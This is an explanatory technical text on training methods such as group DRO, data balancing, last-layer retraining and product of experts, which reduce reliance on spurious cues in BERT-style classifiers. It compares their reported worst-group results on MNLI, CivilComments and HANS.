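Average-loss training weights each group's loss by the group's share of the data, so a rare group has little influence. If every training example has a group label, developers can train on the loss of the worst group instead. The standard method is group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). For BERT on MNLI, it raises worst-group accuracy by about eleven points and lowers average accuracy by one to two points. On CivilComments, simpler methods do about as well.

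### The objective and the algorithm

Group DRO looks for the weights θ that make the largest group loss as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ R_g(\theta)$$

The name comes from an equivalent way of writing the same objective. Suppose the groups could appear in the test data in any proportions q, where the q<sub>g</sub> are not negative and add up to 1. The worst expected loss over all such proportions is

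$$\max_{q}\ \sum_{g} q_g\, R_g(\theta) = \max_{g}\ R_g(\theta)$$

The two sides are equal because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and it reaches that term when q puts all its weight on the worst group. As with accuracy, if the worst-group loss is low, the average loss stays low when the groups' proportions change. Sagawa and colleagues restricted the possible test data to mixtures of known groups because broader definitions can lead to a model that is trained for data that would never occur and does worse on realistic data.

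An obvious algorithm would find the worst group at each step and train on it alone. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings. Theirs keeps a weight q<sub>g</sub> for each of the m groups and changes the weights gradually:

1. Give every group the same weight, 1/m.
2. Draw a batch of training examples and compute each group's mean loss, L<sub>g</sub>.
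3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(ηL<sub>g</sub>), where η is a step size.
4. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Update the model by one gradient step on the weighted loss Σ<sub>g</sub> q<sub>g</sub>L<sub>g</sub>, then return to step 2.

Steps 3 and 4 together are

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{h} q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

For example, take two groups with weights of 0.5, losses of 0.1 and 1.5, and a step size of 1. The first weight becomes 0.5 × e<sup>0.1</sup> = 0.553 and the second 0.5 × e<sup>1.5</sup> = 2.241. Dividing by their sum, 2.793, gives new weights of about 0.20 and 0.80. In the next update of the model, the second group's loss counts about four times as much as the first's.

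Step sizes in practice are much smaller. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* uses a default of 0.01, which would move the weights only to 0.497 and 0.503. If the losses stayed the same, the weights would take 100 updates to reach 0.20 and 0.80, because a group's weight depends on the sum of its past losses. A single unlucky batch therefore has little effect on the weights.

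The same accumulation causes trouble when a small group contains wrong labels. If 10% of a group's labels are wrong at random, even a perfectly calibrated model has an average loss of 0.325 on that group. Suppose the only other group has a loss of 0.1. With a step size of 0.01, the mislabeled group holds 90% of the weight after 1,000 updates, although the model can learn nothing more from it except the errors. Training often runs much longer than this, since three passes over MNLI in batches of 32 take about 19,000 updates. Group DRO gives more weight to a group with high loss whether its examples are hard or mislabeled, so developers should check the labels of small groups before training on them.

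Sagawa and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges when the loss is convex, with an error bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T updates and grows with the number of groups. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the evidence for BERT is experimental. Sagawa and colleagues found that the algorithm took less than 5% more training time than average-loss training, while the developers of SCER, a method described below, measured about 40% more per update.

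### Why group DRO needs early stopping

Group DRO, like reweighting, does almost nothing for a model that fits all its training data. When the loss is zero on every training example, the average loss and the worst-group loss are both at their minimum, however badly the model does on new examples. Training then makes no further updates, because equal losses leave the group weights unchanged and a loss of zero gives no gradient.

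Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this by fine-tuning BERT on MNLI for twenty passes, and then for only three, which is a common choice.

| | Average loss, 20 passes | Group DRO, 20 passes | Average loss, 3 passes | Group DRO, 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group, training pairs | 99.9% | 99.0% | 78.6% | 83.3% |
| Worst group, new pairs | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |
| All new pairs | 82.5% | 82.0% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

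Combining group DRO with early stopping raises worst-group accuracy by twelve points. Group DRO with long training gains less than a point, as does early stopping with the average loss. The model can't fit every training example in three passes, so the objective determines which errors remain, and the average loss leaves more of them in the small groups than group DRO does. Stopping early also reduces memorization. With group DRO, it cuts the difference between training and test accuracy on the worst group from 33 points to 6.

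On the image datasets, Sagawa and colleagues could also prevent a perfect fit to the training data with a much stronger penalty on large weights. On Waterbirds, group DRO with this penalty reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 21.3% for average-loss training with the same penalty. The penalty did not help BERT on MNLI, where worst-group accuracy stayed the same or fell at all seven strengths they tried.

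Regularization doesn't reduce overfitting equally in all groups, and small groups usually still suffer most. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding a term to each group's loss that is larger for smaller groups:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \left\{ R_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

The constant C sets the strength of the adjustment. A C of 1 adds 0.134 to the loss of the smallest Waterbirds group, which has 56 images, and 0.017 to the loss of the largest, which has 3,498, so the model has to reach a lower training loss on the small group. With the adjustment, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. The adjustment was not evaluated on MNLI.

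A common objection to group DRO is that it lowers average accuracy. On MNLI, it does so by 1.4 points, or about 1,700 more errors on the 123,712 test pairs. Standard models tend to do worst on neutral pairs with a negation word, which make up about 1% of the data. If that is the worst group for both the standard and group DRO models, group DRO makes only about 140 fewer errors there. It has the better average only if this group grows to about 12% of the data while the other groups' proportions stay the same relative to each other. Average-loss training is the better choice for a developer who expects new data to resemble MNLI and cares only about the number of errors. Group DRO makes sense when the proportions may change or when errors in a small group matter more.

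### Fixed weights and balanced data

Developers could also use the reweighted loss from the previous section, whose fixed weights make all groups count equally from the start. Sagawa and colleagues found that its worst-group accuracy came within a few points of group DRO's on Waterbirds. On MNLI, however, it reached only 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for average-loss training and 77.7% for group DRO. The fixed weights seem to have overemphasized the rarest group, so the model fitted it closely at the expense of the others, and the method had no way to reduce that group's weight afterwards.

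In theory, fixed group weights can sometimes match group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues proved that if the loss is convex, there are weights for which the group DRO solution is a minimizer of the weighted loss. But finding these weights is as hard as solving the original problem, and without convexity they may not exist. Suppose a model has only three possible settings, with losses on two groups of (0.6, 0.6), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Group DRO selects the first, because its largest loss is 0.6 and the largest loss of each of the others is 1. If the weights sum to 1, the first setting's weighted loss is always 0.6, but at least one of the others has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, so no fixed weights select the first.

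Another option is to balance the data. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of doing so. *Subsampling* discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. *Reweighting* keeps all the examples but draws those in small groups more often, which on average has the same effect as giving them larger fixed weights. Both methods can also balance classes instead of groups, which requires no group labels for training. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of training settings for each method and ran each combination five times.

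| Method | Balances | MNLI, worst group | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | nothing | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Subsampling | classes | 64.9% | 51.2% |
| Reweighting | classes | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Subsampling | groups | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Reweighting | groups | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Group DRO | – | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Balancing the groups did at least as well as group DRO on CivilComments, but on MNLI group DRO was more than eight points ahead of every other method. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how much of the data the cue affects. Few MNLI hypotheses contain a negation word, so balancing gives up a lot to remove a weak correlation.

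The group sizes support this explanation. The smallest MNLI group has 1,521 pairs, so subsampling all six groups to that size keeps 9,126 pairs, or 4% of the training set. Reweighting keeps every pair, but if one pass draws as many pairs as the training set contains, it draws each pair in the smallest group about 23 times. The best reweighted model stopped after two passes, probably because it soon began to memorize those pairs. Surprisingly, the model trained on only 4% of the pairs slightly outperformed the average-loss model on the worst group.

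Idrissi and colleagues estimate that subsampling also trains seven times faster than group DRO. It depends much less on early stopping, too. When they considered only models trained without early stopping and with little regularization, worst-group accuracy over their four datasets fell by an average of 1.5 points for group subsampling, 10.3 for group DRO and 12.0 for group reweighting. The memorization argument in the previous section predicts this difference.

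### Balancing classes without a collapse

Class balancing doesn't need group labels, but repeating examples of the rarer class can make worst-group accuracy collapse during long training, as the previous section described. Idrissi and colleagues avoided much of this problem through their choice of settings, but they used group labels to make that choice. LaBonte and colleagues wanted a method that works with standard settings, so they developed mixture balancing, which combines subsampling and reweighting.

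CivilComments has almost eight non-toxic training comments for each toxic one. Full subsampling would discard 87% of the non-toxic comments, and full reweighting would draw each toxic comment eight times as often as each non-toxic one. Mixture balancing first discards non-toxic comments until the ratio is, for example, 3 to 1. It then draws each toxic comment three times as often as each remaining non-toxic one, so batches contain equal numbers of both. The model trains on about 92,000 non-toxic comments, instead of the 31,000 left by full subsampling, and repeats toxic comments much less often than it would under full reweighting.

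A ratio of 3 to 1 gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.6% on the four-group version of CivilComments, higher than either method alone. On CelebA, the mixture reduced the collapse but did not match plain subsampling.

LaBonte and colleagues showed that developers can choose the ratio without group labels. They picked the model with the highest accuracy on its worst *class* in the validation data, the held-out examples used to compare models. On Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, this led to the same choice as worst-group accuracy did.

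### Refitting the last layer

Balancing and group DRO both train the whole network to rely less on the cue. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that this is usually unnecessary, because average-loss training already produces good features for the intended task. They attribute the problem mainly to the final classifier, which gives the spurious features too much weight.

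They tested this on Waterbirds. A network trained with the usual 95% correlation between bird and background scored 73.8% on its worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds in the test images with plain gray, its worst-group score rose to 93.7%. A network trained with a perfect correlation, and so with no minority examples, went from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks could therefore recognize the birds, but the background outweighed the birds in their predictions.

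Deep feature reweighting (DFR) has two stages. Developers first train the network to minimise average loss, as usual. They then discard the output layer and fit a new one to a small held-out set in which all groups are equally common. The rest of the network stays fixed, so the second stage is just logistic regression.

Kirichenko and colleagues took the held-out examples from the validation data. They kept all of the smallest group and reduced the others to the same size. If the groups have the same shares in MNLI's validation data as in its training data, that leaves about 3,650 of the 82,462 pairs. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. A penalty set many weights to zero so that the classifier could leave out unneeded features. They tuned only the strength of this penalty.

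On MNLI, the new output layer raised worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 82.1%. On the sixteen groups of CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 55.6% to 70.1%, similar to the 69.9% reported for group DRO. Average accuracy there fell by almost five points.

The method can't recover a feature that the network hasn't learned. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a simple digit in the top half and a more complex object in the bottom half. The object always determined the label, and in the most extreme training set the digit also predicted it perfectly. All the networks trained on that set relied entirely on the digit and scored 0% on the worst group. A new classifier could still identify the object from the network's features when it was a second digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably when it was a photograph of a car or truck.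 The method therefore works only if the intended feature is reasonably easy to learn or the training data contain some counterexamples. Pretraining probably helps with text.

Studies disagree somewhat about how much refitting the last layer reduces a model's reliance on spurious features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on medical data and concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves models susceptible to spurious correlations. This is plausible, because the spurious features are still in the network and the new classifier can use them. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) adds that the refitted classifier isn't guaranteed to be the best one for the given features. It also warns developers not to assume that spurious correlations are harmless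 just because the features are good, since the original classifier still uses those features badly.

### Why refitting works

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar reported in 2023 that refitting the last layer helped even when the held-out data had the same group imbalance as the training data. If so, refitting would have some benefit apart from balancing the groups, and group labels might be unnecessary. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found that the benefit comes mainly from better group balance.

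Their first hypothesis involved neural collapse, in which all training examples of a class end up with nearly identical features. They proposed that large groups determine where those features lie, and that fresh data then allows a fairer classifier. But complete collapse didn't occur on any of the four datasets they tested, even after more than three times the usual amount of training.

They then varied the balance directly, making the minority groups from 5% to 100% as large as the majority groups. They did this separately for the first stage and the held-out set, and kept the amount of data in each stage the same. To make the comparison fair, they added the held-out examples to the training data of the single-stage models.

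Refitting produced large gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the held-out set was less balanced. On CivilComments, refitting with a given balance led to almost the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network with that balance, and the correlation between the two accuracies was above 0.9.

The same pattern held without any balancing, where refitting either lowered worst-group accuracy or changed it by less than one standard deviation. On MNLI, where class balancing changes nothing, the original model did better than every refitted version that used no group labels. Hill and colleagues attribute the earlier finding mostly to how that study balanced classes in the first stage. It repeated examples of the rarer class, which lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments, and refitting then recovered the lost accuracy.

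The second stage still requires balanced groups, but developers have to balance only a small held-out set. Hill and colleagues expect DFR, which uses perfectly balanced groups, to be roughly the upper limit for refitting methods that don't use group labels.

### Regularizing the features

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* introduces SCER, which, unlike DFR, trains the whole network. SCER uses group DRO and adds a penalty that discourages the classifier from using directions in the feature space that correspond to the cue.

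To find these directions, SCER computes the mean feature vector of each group. The difference between two groups with the same label but different values of the cue, such as contradictions with and without negation, represents the cue. The difference between two groups with the same value of the cue but different labels represents the task. Averaging over all such pairs gives a spurious direction Δ<sub>spur</sub> and a core direction Δ<sub>core</sub>. The training loss is

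$$L = L_{\text{DRO}} + \lambda_{\text{spur}}\, A(\Delta_{\text{spur}}) - \lambda_{\text{core}}\, A(\Delta_{\text{core}})$$

A measures how strongly the classifier's weights point along a direction, and the two λ's set the strength of each term. The loss falls as the model depends less on the first direction and more on the second.

The paper supports this with a theorem for two classes and two values of the cue. If s and c are the classifier's alignment with the spurious and core directions, the error on the worst group is normally

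$$E_{\text{worst}} = \Phi\left(\frac{s - c}{2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an s of 1 and a c of 2, the error is 31%. Removing the spurious part entirely lowers it to 16%.

The theorem assumes that each group's features are normally distributed, with the same spread in every group, and that some groups are almost absent from the training data. It also uses the signed differences between group means, whereas the method takes their absolute values before averaging. The theorem therefore explains the idea but doesn't prove that the method works for BERT.

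### Results side by side

The next table lists BERT scores from several studies. Comparisons are safest within one study, because each study tuned and trained its models differently. "Held-out" means that the method uses group labels both to fit the last layer and to choose settings.

| Scores from | Method | Group labels used | MNLI, average | MNLI, worst group | CivilComments, worst of 16 groups | CivilComments, worst of 4 groups |
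|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Average loss | none | 82.8% | 65.9% | 55.6% | – |
| | Group DRO | training, validation | 81.4% | 77.7% | 69.9% | – |
| | Last-layer retraining (DFR) | held-out | 82.1% | 74.7% | 70.1% | – |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Class reweighting | validation | – | 68.0% | – | – |
| | Group subsampling | training, validation | – | 68.9% | – | – |
| | Group DRO | training, validation | – | 78.0% | – | – |
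| SCER's developers, main comparison | Average loss | validation | 80.9% | 66.8% | 63.7% | – |
| | Group DRO | training, validation | 81.1% | 76.0% | 70.6% | – |
| | Last-layer retraining (DFR) | held-out | 81.7% | 68.5% | 69.6% | – |
| | SCER | training, validation | 80.4% | 76.8% | 74.0% | – |
| SCER's developers, second comparison | Group DRO, early stopping | training, validation | – | 73.5% | – | 80.4% |
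| | SCER | training, validation | – | 77.9% | – | 82.9% |
| LaBonte and colleagues | Class balancing, mixture | none | – | – | – | 77.6% |

The CivilComments scores from Idrissi and colleagues are missing because it is unclear which column they belong in. Idrissi and colleagues describe training group DRO on the four merged groups, and their scores resemble other sixteen-group results, but LaBonte and colleagues count their study among the four-group studies.

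The table also leaves out average accuracy on CivilComments, which the studies calculate differently. Average-loss training scores 92.1% in Kirichenko and colleagues' study and 85.4% in the SCER study. The SCER average seems to exclude comments that mention none of the eight identities and to count each other comment once for every identity it mentions. Comments that mention these identities are toxic more often and harder to classify.

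On MNLI, group DRO's advantage over average-loss training is well established. Its worst-group accuracy is between 73.5% and 78.0% in every study, compared with about 66% to 68% for average-loss training. Results for last-layer retraining are less consistent. Kirichenko and colleagues found a gain of nearly nine points over average-loss training, but the gain in SCER's main comparison was less than two points.

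SCER has the highest scores in both of its developers' comparisons, but neither margin is strong evidence that it outperforms group DRO. In the main comparison, its lead over group DRO on MNLI is 0.8 points, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.7 over three runs. In the second, its lead is 4.4 points, but the developers took the group DRO score of 73.5% from an earlier study. Sagawa et al. and Idrissi et al. both reached about 78% with group DRO, as high as SCER's score.

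SCER's 3.4-point lead over group DRO on the sixteen CivilComments groups is more convincing. But LISA, a method that trains on blends of two examples, scored 73.7% in the same comparison, only 0.3 points below SCER.

On the four CivilComments groups, mixture balancing comes within three points of group DRO without using any group labels. The scores come from different studies, so the exact difference is uncertain. A small difference is plausible, though, because class balancing directly addresses the rarity of toxic comments. MNLI has no such class imbalance, and only methods that use group labels show large gains there.

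### What the labels cost

The effort needed to label groups depends on the cue. Labelling negation in MNLI takes almost no effort because a program can search each hypothesis for four words, whereas people have to read the comments in CivilComments to label them. Group DRO needs labels for the training and validation comments, while last-layer retraining needs them only for the validation comments, about a seventh of the total.

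Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels are most valuable in the validation data. When they chose models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, every method's worst-group score fell by at least ten points over the four datasets. Group DRO fell from 80.5% to 65.6%. Average-loss training scored 73.5% when they used group labels to choose the model, which was better than group DRO when they chose its model without them. A developer who can label only a few examples should therefore label validation examples first.

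Methods described as needing no group labels often still use them to choose settings. In SCER's comparisons, the developers used worst-group accuracy to select the best version of every method, including average-loss training. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that developers with labeled validation data should use that data to improve the model as well as to choose between models. Worst-class accuracy may be an alternative for developers without group labels, as it was for LaBonte and colleagues. But they tested it only on datasets with unequal classes, so it may be less useful for MNLI.

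Group DRO is also slow to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that developers must train the whole network several times to find good settings, while refitting a last layer takes minutes. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* likewise describes group DRO as relatively demanding to tune.

### Missing, imprecise and uncertain groups

Group DRO protects only the groups that developers define, so a model trained on MNLI's negation groups can still use other cues. But the definition doesn't have to be exact. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment, in which gender is a shortcut for hair color, without giving the algorithm the gender labels. Instead, they gave it labels for lipstick, which correlates with gender, and for four irrelevant attributes, including eyeglasses and smiling. Combined with two hair colors, the five attributes define 64 groups.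 Worst-group accuracy on the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% with average-loss training.

Developers can therefore define groups using several suspected cues, and an attribute related to a cue may be enough. But someone has to suspect the cue or choose a related attribute. Using more attributes also makes the groups smaller, so their losses are noisier and their examples are easier to memorize. The next section covers methods that try to find the groups automatically.

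A known group may also have no training examples. SCER's developers tested this case with colored digits, where color was a shortcut for the label, by removing one combination of color and label from the training set. Worst-group accuracy was 9.7% for average-loss training, 44.1% for group DRO and 59.6% for SCER. Balancing can't help here because the missing group has no examples to repeat, but SCER can still estimate the spurious direction from the remaining groups. The test shows that this can work for a simple cue such as color, but the developers did not repeat it with text.

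Group labels can also be wrong. In another test with colored digits, a program assigned the groups. When its assignments matched the true groups in more than 95% of cases, group DRO averaged 68.2% accuracy on test data with misleading colors. When about 70% matched, group DRO averaged 54.6%. SCER's accuracy fell less, from 72.6% to 65.1%. The standard deviations were as high as seven points, so the size of these drops is uncertain.

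One remedy for uncertain group membership is to give each training example a probability of belonging to each group, instead of assigning it to a single group. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) takes this approach, so a comment that might refer to Muslims contributes partly to that group's loss. With BERT, the method beat the best earlier method it was compared with by 3.7% on CivilComments and 2.3% on MNLI.

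## Reducing shortcuts without group labels

Group DRO and last-layer retraining require someone to identify the cue and label examples for it. Developers can avoid much of this work by using a second model to find examples where a cue points to the wrong label, or by changing the training task so that one cue is no longer enough to solve it. But many of these methods still use group labels in the validation data to choose settings.

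### Training around a biased model

The product-of-experts method uses two classifiers. Developers first train a weak one that relies on the cue, such as a network that is given only the hypothesis. They then freeze it and train the main model so that their combined prediction is the right label. Learning the cue adds little to the combined prediction, because the weak model already uses it. After training, developers use the main model alone.

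*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) combines the two by adding their logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. If the weak model's logit for label j is w<sup>j</sup> and the main model's is m<sup>j</sup>, the combined logit is

$$e^j = w^j + m^j$$

Adding logits amounts to multiplying the two models' probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1:

$$p_e(j) = \frac{p_w(j)\, p_m(j)}{\sum_k p_w(k)\, p_m(k)}$$

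The loss is −log p<sub>e</sub>(y), where y is the right label, and its gradient with respect to the main model's logit for y is p<sub>e</sub>(y) − 1. The main model therefore learns little from a pair when the combination already gives the right label a probability close to 1.

Suppose a hypothesis contains "never", and the weak model gives contradiction a probability of 90% and the other two labels 5% each, while the untrained main model gives each label one third. The combined probabilities are also 90%, 5% and 5%. The table shows the size of the gradient for two possible correct labels.

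| Right label | Ordinary training | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction (the cue is right) | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Entailment (the cue is wrong) | 0.67 | 0.95 |

At this point, ordinary training weights both pairs equally, while product of experts gives the minority pair 9.5 times as much weight as the easy one.

Earlier versions of the method needed a weak model designed for a particular cue. *Learning from others' mistakes* instead trains the weak model in the ordinary way, without specifying which cues it should learn. The method then depends heavily on the weak model's ability, because a weak model that is too good gets many pairs right by genuine inference, and the main model learns little from those pairs.

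The method can also overcorrect. If the weak model's 90% is exactly right for some pair, the loss is lowest when the main model gives all three labels equal probability. Used alone, the main model would then favor no label, even though "never" is often a legitimate reason to expect a contradiction.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested product of experts with a weak model that used ten single words with high pointwise mutual information. In what they describe as a single run, BERT reached 60.5% accuracy on HANS, compared with an average of 52.4% for average-loss training, and its MNLI accuracy hardly changed. The gain on HANS is a little puzzling, since no single word can express the overlap between two sentences. The weak model may have made the main model less likely to predict entailment in general.

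A more recent study offers only weak evidence. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trained ELECTRA-small, a 14-million-parameter pretrained model, on SNLI. Accuracy fell from 89.3% to 89.1%, and the share of answers that matched those of a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.0%. Despite the title, the method does not multiply probabilities. It weights each training example by the weak model's confidence c, the highest probability it gives to any label:

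$$\text{weight} = \frac{1}{c^{1.5} + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant. This formula ignores whether the weak model is right. If it is confident that "Nobody is sleeping" is a contradiction but the pair is an entailment, the pair gets a *low* weight, whereas product of experts would give it a large gradient.

The study also reports two different accuracies for the hypothesis-only model, 57.7% and 45.8%. The second fits the other results better. If it is correct, even a perfect classifier would match the hypothesis-only model 45.8% of the time, so a match rate of 45.0% is weak evidence about remaining bias. On 150 test pairs with both negation and high overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six pairs. Mathew did not test on HANS and labels the comparison of weighting strengths as simulated.

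### Learning from the first model's errors

*Just Train Twice* (2021) uses a model's mistakes as a substitute for group labels. Developers train a classifier with the average loss, stop early or regularize it, and collect the set E of training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second model in which those examples count λ times as much as the others:

$$L(\theta) = \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

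Suppose the first model's errors on 1,000 training examples are like those in the first section, so that it misclassifies 35 of the 50 minority examples and 19 of the 950 majority examples. If λ is 20, the minority examples' share of the total weight rises from 5% to 35% without any group labels.

This method depends on the first model making enough mistakes of the right kind. If the first model memorizes the whole training set, the error set E is empty and the second run is ordinary training. If only a few errors remain, many of them may be mislabeled or unusual examples, which the second run repeats heavily. Ravuru and Srivastava left the method out of their CivilComments experiments because BERT's error rate was only about 3%, too low for the second stage to converge.

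Other researchers got Just Train Twice to work on the same dataset, so stopping earlier or using different settings would probably avoid the failure. *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues, 2023) lists the method's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments as 67.8%, compared with 61.3% for average-loss training, using scores from Idrissi and colleagues' study. On MNLI, the method gained nothing over average-loss training (67.5% against 67.6%).

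In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments on HANS, Just Train Twice raised BERT's accuracy by 5.8 points but lowered RoBERTa's by 2.0. BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from about 5% to 31%, but its accuracy on entailed pairs fell from about 99% to 85%. Part of the change therefore came from BERT predicting non-entailment more often, whether or not that was correct.

Pretraining also seems to reduce the benefit of Just Train Twice. On the Waterbirds images, Kulkarni and colleagues found that the method raised worst-group accuracy from 10.1% to 49.9% in a network trained from scratch, but only from 85.4% to 85.9% in a pretrained one. On a small sample of CivilComments, the gain was 4.7 points without pretraining and 0.6 with it. A large improvement in a network trained from scratch is therefore a poor guide to how much the method will help BERT.

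### Asking a language model to label the cue

If developers know the cue but labeling it by hand would cost too much, a language model can label it instead. In *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 whether each training example contained a given attribute, such as a negation word or a mention of race, religion or gender. They grouped the examples by label and predicted attribute, then trained with group DRO. For the text tasks, they trained only a linear classifier on features from a fine-tuned RoBERTa.

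Llama 2 was much better at detecting the attribute than at doing the task. On CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy was 86.7% for the attribute and 59.3% for toxicity. On MNLI, the figures were 92.4% and 76.5%. Instructing the model to ignore the attribute when judging toxicity lowered worst-group accuracy to 52.8%. A model can therefore recognize a cue well and still not follow an instruction to disregard it.

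Setlur and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger models had a smaller gap between average and worst-group accuracy when detecting the attribute, but not when doing the task. Adding 128 solved examples to the prompt didn't help the worst group either. At least for these fairly old models, scale improved the labels available for robust training, but the training was still needed.

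| Method | MNLI, average | MNLI, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, prompted | 84.8% | 76.5% | 85.8% | 59.3% |
| Average loss | 87.7% | 67.3% | 92.4% | 61.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 72.8% | 90.5% | 72.7% |
| Group DRO, attribute labeled by Llama 2 | 84.6% | 81.3% | 88.7% | 77.8% |
| Group DRO, true attribute labels | 84.4% | 81.5% | 86.5% | 80.2% |

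Predicted labels worked almost as well as true ones. Setlur and colleagues also prove a bound on worst-group error that combines the error expected from group DRO with true labels and the language model's error in detecting the attribute, so the guarantee weakens gradually as labeling mistakes increase.

The CivilComments result is more useful than the MNLI result, because negation in MNLI is easy to label anyway. In the table, prompted Llama 2 scores nine points higher on MNLI's worst group than models trained on the average loss, which complicates the paper's claim that prompted models are no more robust.

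A person still has to describe the attribute, so the method can't find a cue that nobody suspects. Setlur and colleagues leave automatic discovery of such cues to future work.

### Finding the cues automatically

Ravuru and Srivastava automate the discovery as well, with a system called UNMASK. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. One rule checks whether the sentences share more than half the words of the shorter one. Qwen3-32B, another language model, checks the code, GPT-4o repairs faulty rules, and the system merges duplicates. This reduced 625 proposals to 172 for MNLI, and 1,695 to 223 for CivilComments.
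2. The system runs every rule on the 5,000 examples and tests whether it predicts a label. The association must hold in one part of the data and again in the rest. Negation passed, for instance, because about 53% of hypotheses with a negation word were contradictions, compared with 28% of the others. The ten highest-scoring rules go on to the next step.
3. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the right label, and Qwen3-32B judges the label of each new version without seeing the original one. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls clearly after the edit, the system counts the cue as one that the classifier uses.
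4. The confirmed rules, combined with the labels, divide the training set into groups. Developers can then refit the last layer on balanced groups or use the rules as the weak model in a product of experts.

The third step matters because a correlation in the data may not affect the classifier. BERT used nine of the ten MNLI cues, and RoBERTa used six. Removing an overlap cue lowered the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points on average. The cue with the strongest association, "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, failed the test for both models, but the test had only 27 edited examples of it, too few to rule out an effect.

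A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits kept the right label. An accepted edit can still contain negation, though. In one example about temples in Nepal, GPT-4o replaced "neither", "nor" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The edited sentence passed the negation check because the rule's word list includes "can't" but not "cannot".

UNMASK can also treat real evidence as a shortcut. One of its ten CivilComments rules looks for insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", and removing them had the largest effect. An insult may be harmless in context, but it is clearly relevant to whether a comment is toxic. Six other rules contain identity terms, which together cover all eight identities in the dataset except male and female. UNMASK can't detect cues that are hard to write as code, including topic and style. It also can't detect class imbalance, although balancing the groups happens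 to correct it.

### Results for UNMASK

The next table compares several ways of using the discovered cues, with results averaged over three runs. It includes Just Train Twice, which doesn't use the cues, for comparison. "Weighted" product of experts also gives more weight to rare combinations of label and cue.

| Method | HANS: BERT | HANS: RoBERTa | MNLI worst group: BERT | MNLI worst group: RoBERTa | CivilComments worst group: BERT | CivilComments worst group: RoBERTa |
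|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 52.4% | 74.5% | 62.1% | 71.3% | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | – | – | 37.9% | 70.9% | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Retraining the whole network on balanced groups | 56.8% | 76.7% | 68.6% | 74.0% | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| Product of experts | 63.8% | 78.0% | 71.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| Weighted product of experts | 65.0% | 78.6% | 73.2% | 77.0% | 64.7% | 61.8% |
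| Just Train Twice | 58.2% | 72.5% | 62.5% | 70.1% | – | – |

On HANS, weighted product of experts raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points and RoBERTa's by 4.1. For BERT, accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from about 5% to 37%, and accuracy on entailed pairs fell from about 99% to 93%. BERT with this training still scored well below RoBERTa without it, so better pretraining helped more than removing the cue in this comparison.

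UNMASK's advantage over simpler ways of finding cues is uncertain. On non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs, product of experts averaged 54% with UNMASK's cues and about 40% with the ten single words. But the 54% is an average of three runs that scored 37%, 51% and 75%, and the 40% comes from one run.

On CivilComments, last-layer retraining raised BERT's worst-group accuracy by 13 points to 71.8%. Kirichenko and colleagues reached a similar 70.1% with human group labels. The 71.8% result used nine of the ten rules, and using all ten gave 70.7%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

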